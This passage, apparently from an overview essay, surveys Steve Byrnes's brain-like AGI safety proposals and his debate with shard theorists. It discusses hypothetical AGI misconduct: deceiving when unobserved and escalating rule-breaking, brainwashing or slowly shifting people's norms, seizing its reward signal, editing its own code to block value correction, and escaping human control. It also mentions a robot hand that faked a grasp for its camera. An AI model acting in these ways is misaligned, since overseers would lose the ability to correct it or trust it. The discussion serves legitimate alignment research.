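If disapproval also grows tenfold, the threshold rises to about 0.51. Disapproval would have to grow twelvefold, to −600, to restore the original threshold of 0.61. So a setting that was safe during testing would remain safe only if the AGI's aversion to overriding people grew about as fast as its power to please them. The numbers are invented, and real motives may not add up so simply. For example, a person who takes pride in respecting others may refuse to consider some plans, however high the benefit.

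The calculation also assumes that the AGI cannot change what people approve of. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an AGI might follow society's norms at every step while gradually shifting them, without quite intending to, until people welcomed hedonium. In the toy example, if people came to approve of forced bliss as much as they approved of having their wishes respected, forced bliss would score higher at any positive value of w.

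The optimist answers that this assumes the AGI's pride is short-sighted. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single ASI could notice that its actions were slowly changing people's judgement, see this as bad, and stop. The pessimist objects that pride was supposed to be safe because it does not aim at future outcomes, yet the optimist now relies on it to protect the future. Byrnes answers that Approval Reward produces both desires about how to act now and desires about the future. An AGI might see being kind now and helping to bring about a good future as parts of one story about what kind of agent it is.

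Byrnes concludes that the problem could be solved in principle, though designers could easily get the balance wrong. The optimist's answer works only if the AGI already thinks it is bad to manipulate people slowly, and it is still unclear whether human-like drives would lead it to think so.

### Honesty without a chance of being caught

Approval Reward can restrain an AGI only if it keeps working when the AGI has nothing to fear from people. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. He suspects the picture comes to mind only because being caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies nobody would ever discover. If it also wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

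In *Social drives 2* (November 2025), Byrnes argues that Approval Reward discourages secret wrongdoing, at least in the short term. A secret misdeed feels bad because it resembles earlier ones that were discovered. Similarly, a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing that the spider cannot get out. But power can weaken the effect of other people's disapproval. Powerful people often end up surrounded by flunkies, partly because they can choose their company and partly because their subordinates are eager to please them. An ASI would have much more control over its audience than they do.

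Pride seems to depend less on an audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and people don't try to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. After reconsidering his own case, Byrnes concluded that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet when he is confident that he is right, he will openly disagree with someone who will think less of him for it. The difference matters because a callous AGI that feared only being caught would wait until it could misbehave undetected.

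One reader was not convinced, and suggested that Byrnes's confidence might include an expectation that others would eventually agree with him, which is hard to rule out by introspection. It is also unclear how long pride would last. People's judgment and behavior can deteriorate when they are isolated or when nobody can check their power. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, but Lee's power was not absolute.

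Byrnes gives a more extreme case in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will annoy an alien he can never meet, and 100,000 people will be spared HIV. He presses it, and Omega's offers get worse each day. On the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his wife. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

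He compares this with an AGI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour. The AGI breaks a small rule without being caught and still receives its reward. Each success makes it more willing to break rules, until it tries something catastrophic. Byrnes would not escalate like this because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant to him, whereas the AGI receives no such punishment for misdeeds it keeps secret.

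A commenter thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. The commenter argued that people behave well largely because they depend on one another and the police may catch them, and cited how colonial powers behaved in Africa when nobody could stop them. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that kind motives are possible, and makes no claim about how common they are. An AGI would therefore need the drives of unusually trustworthy people, and nobody yet knows how those drives differ from everyone else's.

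Another commenter doubted that an AGI would care about human approval. Birds have preferences, but people do not ask whether birds approve of their lunch or their choice of partner. An AGI might regard humans similarly and seek the approval of other AGIs instead. Byrnes replied that the answer would depend on a much more detailed design, in which programmers could adjust many settings, including some with no counterpart in the brain. The objection is serious for his proposed circuit because its reward grows with how much seems to be at stake. A superintelligence might have very little at stake in its dealings with any human, so designers would probably have to set the level of stakes themselves.

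Byrnes currently thinks that pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. His best candidate for that is the desire-first route to honesty. His main evidence for this route is his own character, though he has never had that kind of power.

### Whether to keep updating the AGI's values

If people's pride depends on occasional contact with others who can shame them, designers might look for the mechanism behind this dependence and change it in an AGI. Byrnes's pessimist doubts they could, because of a more general dilemma about learning.

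In Byrnes's model, a brain-like AGI learns beliefs and desires by separate processes. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what someone believes but not what they want. The AGI must keep learning about the world to do anything important, but programmers could stop it from updating its desires. It is unclear whether they should.

Suppose the programmers let the AGI's desires keep updating. The AGI receives signals that label some things good and others bad, and its desires come to match those signals more and more closely, including their mistakes. If the signals include human feedback, for example, the AGI may learn that it can get good feedback by kidnapping people's families. New technology makes this worse, because it creates situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended.

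If they instead stop the updates while the AGI is still well behaved, its desires will rest on concepts, such as "human flourishing", that continue to change as it learns. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which fits some meanings of "helping" and conflicts with others. A human would think about the case from several angles and see how each one felt. An AGI that could not update its desires might decide almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it had no feelings about, and become callous.

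Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because they use "flourishing" largely as a synonym for "good". When they ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so the concept always seems to give a sensible answer. An AGI would need similar reactions to use the concept the same way. This is a reason to give it social instincts, but designers must still decide when those instincts should update.

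According to Byrnes, the brain's solution is to update selectively. The predictor that recognises people learns only when people are present, which helps explain why people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends. Byrnes at first thought this pause in learning largely explained human decency, but in July 2026 he wrote that he had overstated the connection. Pausing updates can also produce phobias, and it matters more that the reward depends on whether others seem happy.

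A similar dilemma applies to particular values. Locking in the belief that torture is bad prevents moral growth and makes the AGI brittle when its picture of the world changes, but without locking it in, designers cannot predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. For a long time, Byrnes rejected each plan for one of these reasons, then rejected the alternative for the other. He now points out that humanity would face the same choice even if AGI were impossible. He leans towards letting the AGI's values change, as humans' do, and trusting it to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. He and shard theorists disagree about, among other things, how far early values can survive later learning.

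A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that language models may already handle unfamiliar moral questions better than people. Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, can reason carefully about strange cases, and the reader would prefer a being with its morality to a randomly chosen human as ruler of the world. The reader pointed out that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery, and concluded that much of the best morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, and that an AGI could learn it from them.

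Byrnes replied that today's language models are "basically fine" because they imitate humans, but he does not expect ASI to work that way. He added that competition would favour AIs that are more aggressive and willing to bend rules. He also thinks people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, so an AGI without such drives might understand human morality without caring about it. On the strange cases, he noted that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly unfamiliar case would be more like an ancient Egyptian encountering the modern world.

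But the reader had used the same example against him. An ancient Egyptian might find today's morality appalling, so human instincts may not cope well with radical change either. Byrnes conceded that he might be missing something and said he might write a follow-up. In his reply, he explains why good behaviour in language models might not carry over to a different kind of AI, but he does not show that human-like drives would do better.

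### A truth-seeking adviser

Byrnes's tentative choice in July 2026 was to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". This AGI could read every book and website but not change anything. It would try to work out what humanity should do about superintelligence and discuss the options with people. It would enjoy understanding things, take pride in telling the truth, and keep pressing a point when it thought someone was making an important mistake.

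Byrnes judges the plan against a scenario in which one group has already built a powerful brain-like AGI, others will follow within a year or two at most, and efforts to halt AI development have failed. A good plan must then meet three conditions. Programmers must know how to install the motive, people must be willing to go along with the plan, and the AGI must, within months, help protect the world from somebody else's misaligned ASI. An AGI that safely cured cancer would not meet the last condition, because the next group could still build a dangerous one.

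Byrnes thinks an obedient assistant would be harder to get right, even though it might seem safer. An assistant that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. One that took pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, would still tend to flatter, because most people don't find it helpful when someone refuses to drop an argument. An assistant that was willing to argue would be the same as the truth-seeking AGI. An assistant also helps people with whatever they are already doing, and few of them are trying to protect the world from ASI.

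An autonomous guardian would decide what to do and then do it. Byrnes is fairly confident that a competent one could prevent anyone from creating a rogue ASI. He also expects it would escape human control and could shape the whole future as it liked, so its idea of a good future would have to be almost exactly right. It would invent new technologies and perhaps improve itself, which would expose its values to larger distribution shifts. An adviser would face some of these shifts only after it had begun to work on the problem, though hard thinking about philosophy could disrupt its concepts too.

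Byrnes also considered an AGI that would solve one engineering problem and do nothing else. He cannot think of a problem whose solution would be enough. One suggestion is to run copies of human brains on computers, but the AGI would first have to find a way to scan the trillions of connections in a brain, and it might have only months to do so.

A reader suggested making an AI so averse to risk that it would accept a small guaranteed payment over a gamble on taking control, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley's report *Risk-Averse AIs*. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and honest advice saves the AI from a rival ASI only if people follow it. Honest advice could then be the better choice only if people were more than 50% likely to follow it. The AI might also prefer to give pleasing but useless advice and collect its payment. The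 reader answered that people should let such AIs act without having every plan approved. Byrnes objected that an AI with that much freedom could take what it wanted at no risk, so it would already be out of control.

Byrnes prefers the truth-seeking AGI to these alternatives, but he writes of it, "I hate it and expect it to fail". The AGI might be wrong, since disagreeable nerds often disagree with one another. It might care so much about the future that it escapes to take charge, or so little that it neglects the most important questions. Byrnes thinks a middle course is possible because some people seem to manage it.

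People might not believe an AGI even if it were truthful and correct. Byrnes suspects that protecting the world from ASI would require drastic and unpopular action, and that people would be strongly tempted to put it off. An AGI could earn trust through accurate forecasts or discoveries in mathematics. It could also be extremely persuasive, but that would make any error or hidden motive more dangerous. If people ignored its warnings about misaligned ASI, another group could still build one.

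## Where Byrnes agrees and disagrees with shard theory

Byrnes's plan depends on predicting what an AGI will come to want, given its drives and its experiences. Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, tries to answer the same question. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, describes the aim as explaining how a reinforcement learner's values depend on its "reinforcement schedules", meaning which events bring reward and when.

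Pope and Turner assumed, following Byrnes, that the cortex starts with mostly random local connections. They also assumed that it learns by predicting what comes next and from rewards issued by innate circuits. Like Byrnes, they concluded that genes supply a reward system and that people learn their particular values during life.

Byrnes had small disagreements with shard theory from the start. Pope and Turner called the reward circuitry "crude", while Byrnes thinks it is intricate. He guessed that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. He also complained that they said "values" where he would say "desires". They defined a value as any influence on decisions that depends on context, so a taste for donuts counts as one.

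One commenter called shard theory "mostly a sexy name for Steve Byrnes' picture of drives in the brain", plus some suggestive talk of shards as agents and some claims about alignment. A shard theorist agreed that the theory "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes and knew of no neuroscience on which the two disagreed. But the theorist said that shard theory puts more emphasis on how learned values compete and bargain, and on how biases and moral reflection arise. The theorist also denied that shards are agents, saying that most pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

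### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. Suppose an innate circuit triggers a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip it, and the reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to the sip. At first this produces little more than a reflex to reach for any pouch in view.

Later, when the baby has a rough mental model of the room, she turns around, finds a juice pouch behind her and drinks. The reward now also strengthens her tendency to turn around when she believes there is juice behind her. After many episodes like this, she can plan how to get juice that she cannot see. The juice shard is the whole collection of learned influences that steer her towards juice.

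A shard is most active in situations like those in which it formed. When several shards are active, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely, which Pope and Turner call "bidding". They use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child but few would donate the price of the shoes to save a distant one. Most of the rewards that taught people to help children came when they were face to face with a child.

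Turner and colleagues later looked for goals of this kind in a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. By changing a single internal value, they could often steer the network to a place they chose. When they subtracted a pattern associated with the cheese, the network ignored the cheese. This is evidence that training can produce several separable goals, at least in a simple system. But Pope and Turner reported a pigeon experiment that seemed to contradict their account of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it.

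In October 2024, Turner still considered shard theory "broadly correct" but wished he had called it a "frame". He also found it harder to apply to chatbots than to agents.

### What the genes can specify

Turner argued that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death, because a circuit built by genes could not locate the learned concept of death. This is the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes largely agrees, and adds that some cultures might have two concepts of death and that young children have none. But he leaves open the possibility that innate circuits find a concept indirectly, with the help of learning.

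In Byrnes's proposed social circuits, innate detectors train predictors that then respond to thoughts about people. Pope accepted the general idea in 2022, when he cited Byrnes's predictors as a way for genes to have "pointers" into what a person has learned. Judging from their texts, the remaining difference appears to be about how much specialised social machinery people need.

Pope and Turner suggested that a simple smile detector linked to reward, plus a tendency to look at large eyes, might be enough for people to start caring about children. This idea is attractive because the genes would need to specify little, and engineers could copy it easily. But it leaves some emotions unexplained. Pope and Turner said they did not understand how the brain punishes people with embarrassment after they send a drunken text. When a reader asked about romantic jealousy, a shard theorist answered "I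 don't know", then speculated about culture and bad experiences of ending up alone.

Byrnes's circuit could explain embarrassment, because it responds to what others seem to feel about oneself. It also explains how concern for a friend could last when the friend is absent and there is no smile to see. But it requires more machinery, some of which nobody has found. The choice matters to an engineer because an AGI rewarded for visible smiles could learn to produce smiles by any means available.

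Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejected the argument about death altogether. He wrote that evolution keeps whichever genetic variants build brains that work better, so it does not need to locate a concept in an adult brain. He thought Turner's reasoning would also imply that genes could not build a spine or a retina. He pointed out that jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which in effect build an avoidance of death into the body.

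The shard theorists replied that they were asking how a brain develops, and did not doubt that evolution can favour animals that avoid death. A commenter said babies are born with a blink reflex but not with an abstract fear of dying. Turner imagined frogs that learn to recognise a deadly undercurrent with no fixed sensory signs. Evolution might be unable to make the frogs fear it directly, and biologists who saw how well they avoided other dangers might never notice that this fear was missing.

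Miller is right that failing to imagine a developmental route does not show that none exists. But his examples do not show that genes can target an abstract concept, because animals could avoid most deaths through separate reactions to heights, predators and rotten food.

### The heritability objection

Miller's other main objection was that shard theory underestimates how much people inherit their values. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that comes from genetic differences. Miller said that for behavioural traits it tends to rise as children grow up. He argued that heritability should fall if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience shaped everything else.

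Pope replied, "I completely disagree." He argued that the reward system acts throughout life, so genes can keep shaping values long after birth. An untrained reinforcement learning program acts at random, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function with training. Pope also saw no reason to think everyone has the same reward circuitry. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

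Byrnes, who finds twin studies compelling, gave a similar answer. He imagined Alice, whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who never hears any as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to find the ideas that suit her drives. He added that the drives themselves change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

Miller also cited brain scans that show genetic influence in every part of the brain. Byrnes thinks this is compatible with learning from scratch. Engineers fix the overall layout of an image-recognition network before training, and the layout affects which patterns the network learns easily, but the network still has to learn them. Differences in such a layout could also make a skill heritable without any gene that encodes the skill, which is how Turner explained the heritability of mathematical ability.

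These replies show that shard theory is compatible with high heritability, not that it is correct. The trend with age is weak evidence. A cross-national twin study of personality found that heritability falls over the lifespan as experiences accumulate, and a theory in which both drives and experience matter can explain a change in either direction. Human heritability also cannot show what would happen to an AGI raised in a radically different way, because nearly everyone in these studies had a human childhood.

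### Reward is not the optimization target

In 2022, Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to want reward itself as their main goal. Suppose a programmer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts that came before it, which were mostly about rubbish. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no obvious motive to, and doing so might even make it care less about rubbish.

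Mathematical theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but these theorems assume that the learner tries everything. Turner pointed out that an agent to which such a theorem applied would cross the world to take cocaine if cocaine was rewarding enough. No real agent explores so thoroughly, and one that tried every possible action would soon kill itself.

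Byrnes had earlier remarked that even experts sometimes talk "sloppily" as if such agents plan to maximise reward. Turner thought the problem was more than loose wording, because he had himself believed that they do while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning. Byrnes would have weakened Turner's claim to say that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, and would have limited it to a class of model-based algorithms that includes human learning.

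A critic in the same discussion objected that reward almost never matches the intended task exactly. If people rate an AI's work, for example, the AI can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what will please them. The critic thought avoiding a few situations would not stop the AI from learning to do this. Byrnes agreed that it would learn this, all else being equal, but said details of the learning algorithm could favour a different motive even if that motive led to slightly less reward.

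Both sides therefore accept that the same rewards can produce different motives. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes notes that any history of rewards is consistent with a desire for reward itself. Turner takes this ambiguity as a reason to doubt that agents will seize their own reward signal, while Byrnes sees it mainly as a way training can go wrong.

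Turner has since narrowed the claim. In 2023 he limited the essay to model-free algorithms, which do not use a model of the world to plan, though he expected similar conclusions for many model-based ones. Byrnes's AGI would be model-based, so the argument applies to it less directly. In 2025 Turner added that he had overlooked how language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. They could have thoughts about reward from the start of that training, and training on human ratings "may well reinforce such thoughts".

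### Whether early values last

Shard theorists stress that the order of experiences matters and that an agent can act to protect the values it already has. A person who cares about others would refuse a pill that made them 10% more comfortable with murder, because they can foresee what they would do after taking it. If an AGI learned to care about people before it was capable enough to manage its own training, it might protect that concern in the same way.

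Byrnes puts more weight than shard theory does on what happens after a desire forms. On his view, the brain continually compares its desires with the rewards that follow, and a desire that keeps failing to bring reward fades. For example, people who become depressed may lose the wish to do things that no longer give them pleasure. This process also means that adults with similar drives tend to find similar ways of living. Byrnes told Turner's critic that the reward function has an "outsized impact" on people's goals, though other things matter too.

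A simplified version of the learning rule shows where the two views diverge:

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × (reward − old strength)

Suppose a desire has a strength of 1 and acting on it no longer brings reward. After ten attempts its strength is about 0.35, and after 44 it is below 0.01. But if the agent avoids every situation that would weaken the desire, its strength stays at 1. These figures are invented to illustrate that the outcome depends on how many corrections the agent experiences.

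Byrnes accepts that agents can avoid such corrections. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. An agent with foresight will also avoid irreversible actions, such as dropping an anvil on its head, so it never learns how rewarding they would be. An AGI could go further and change its own code to stop its desires from updating. Byrnes thinks most AGIs would want to do this if they cared about the distant future, just as a man in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is.

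Both sides accept that values don't always resist change. Byrnes points out that people often welcome the way their desires change with age, and Pope and Turner observed that many people who fear spiders would like to stop. They disagree mostly about whether this resistance is stronger than the forces that change values. Byrnes considers dependence on early experience a real problem, but calls it "minor" compared with the danger that an AGI's concepts will shift as it learns.

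Shard theory could also become less accurate as systems get smarter. In *What should we think about shard theory*, a later forum discussion, one participant argued that the theory describes current language models well but could fail for more reflective systems. The competing shards might settle into one consistent set of goals, which the system would then pursue single-mindedly. A smarter system might also form an accurate concept of reward and start to want it. If so, early values might survive only in part, even without further outside correction.

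### What designers should work on

In 2022, Turner advised designers to stop looking for a goal that would be safe for an AI to maximise. He said they should instead use rewards to build good habits of thought, and plan what the AI experiences and when. For example, they should keep the reward button away from an AI until it understands what pressing the button would do to it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

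A reader objected that people learn to cooperate because they live among equals who can punish them, and a powerful AI would not. A shard theorist replied that designers have more control over an AI's rewards than anyone has over a person's, so they can reward cooperation directly. Another reader thought this would reward successful deception. In one well-known case, a robot hand learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only seemed to grasp an object. The shard theorist answered that human values also grew out of imperfect rewards, so anyone who thinks such a process must fail in an AI has to explain why it sometimes works in people.

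Byrnes says that the human reward function responds to thoughts, and he believes that rewards based only on visible results always produce badly misaligned AGI. A carefully planned series of experiences would not fix this, because the AGI would keep learning from the same faulty rewards after the series ended.

But Byrnes thinks the shard theorists' approach could eventually produce an aligned AGI if designers could read its innermost plans perfectly and reward only good ones. They might then be able to hand it control of its own rewards. Parents cannot do this, because they can neither read their children's thoughts nor directly control their rewards. Designers cannot yet read an AGI's thoughts that well either. *The technical alignment problem* describes a "terrifying handoff" in which the AGI must acquire good motives before it can block further changes to them.

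The two approaches are compatible, since Byrnes's formula includes life experience as well as drives, but they suit different expectations about AI. Turner later became less attached to planning which shards would form, because he expected the most important AIs to be language models with tools. His work at Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2025 included training language models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as the user's opinion. Byrnes still expects a different kind of AGI, for which someone would have to write a reward function.

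### An AGI with an unusual upbringing

Shard theory and Byrnes's account imply different forecasts for an AGI with human-like drives and a strange childhood, though neither side has stated its forecast explicitly. Suppose two copies of an AGI with identical drives each live through the equivalent of 20 years in about a week, mostly by watching recordings of people, but each copy sees different recordings.

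If shard theory is right, each copy would be kindest in situations like those it had watched. It might care much more about a crying person on a screen than about a thousand people listed in a spreadsheet. The copies could develop lasting differences in values, and each might protect its own values once it understood how training could change them.

On Byrnes's account, the copies should become more alike after they enter the same world, because the same reward function would keep correcting both. Good early lessons would therefore do little to make up for badly designed drives. Social motives could be slow to correct, since he thinks some of the relevant predictors learn only when people are present.

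Self-modification could make the early differences permanent even if Byrnes is right about learning. People take decades to grow up and cannot rewire their own brains, but an AGI might be able to edit its code within days. Researchers could test the two views on simpler systems by training copies on different experiences, then moving them to a shared environment, while preventing them from altering themselves. Converging motives would support Byrnes's view, and lasting differences would support the shard theorists'.
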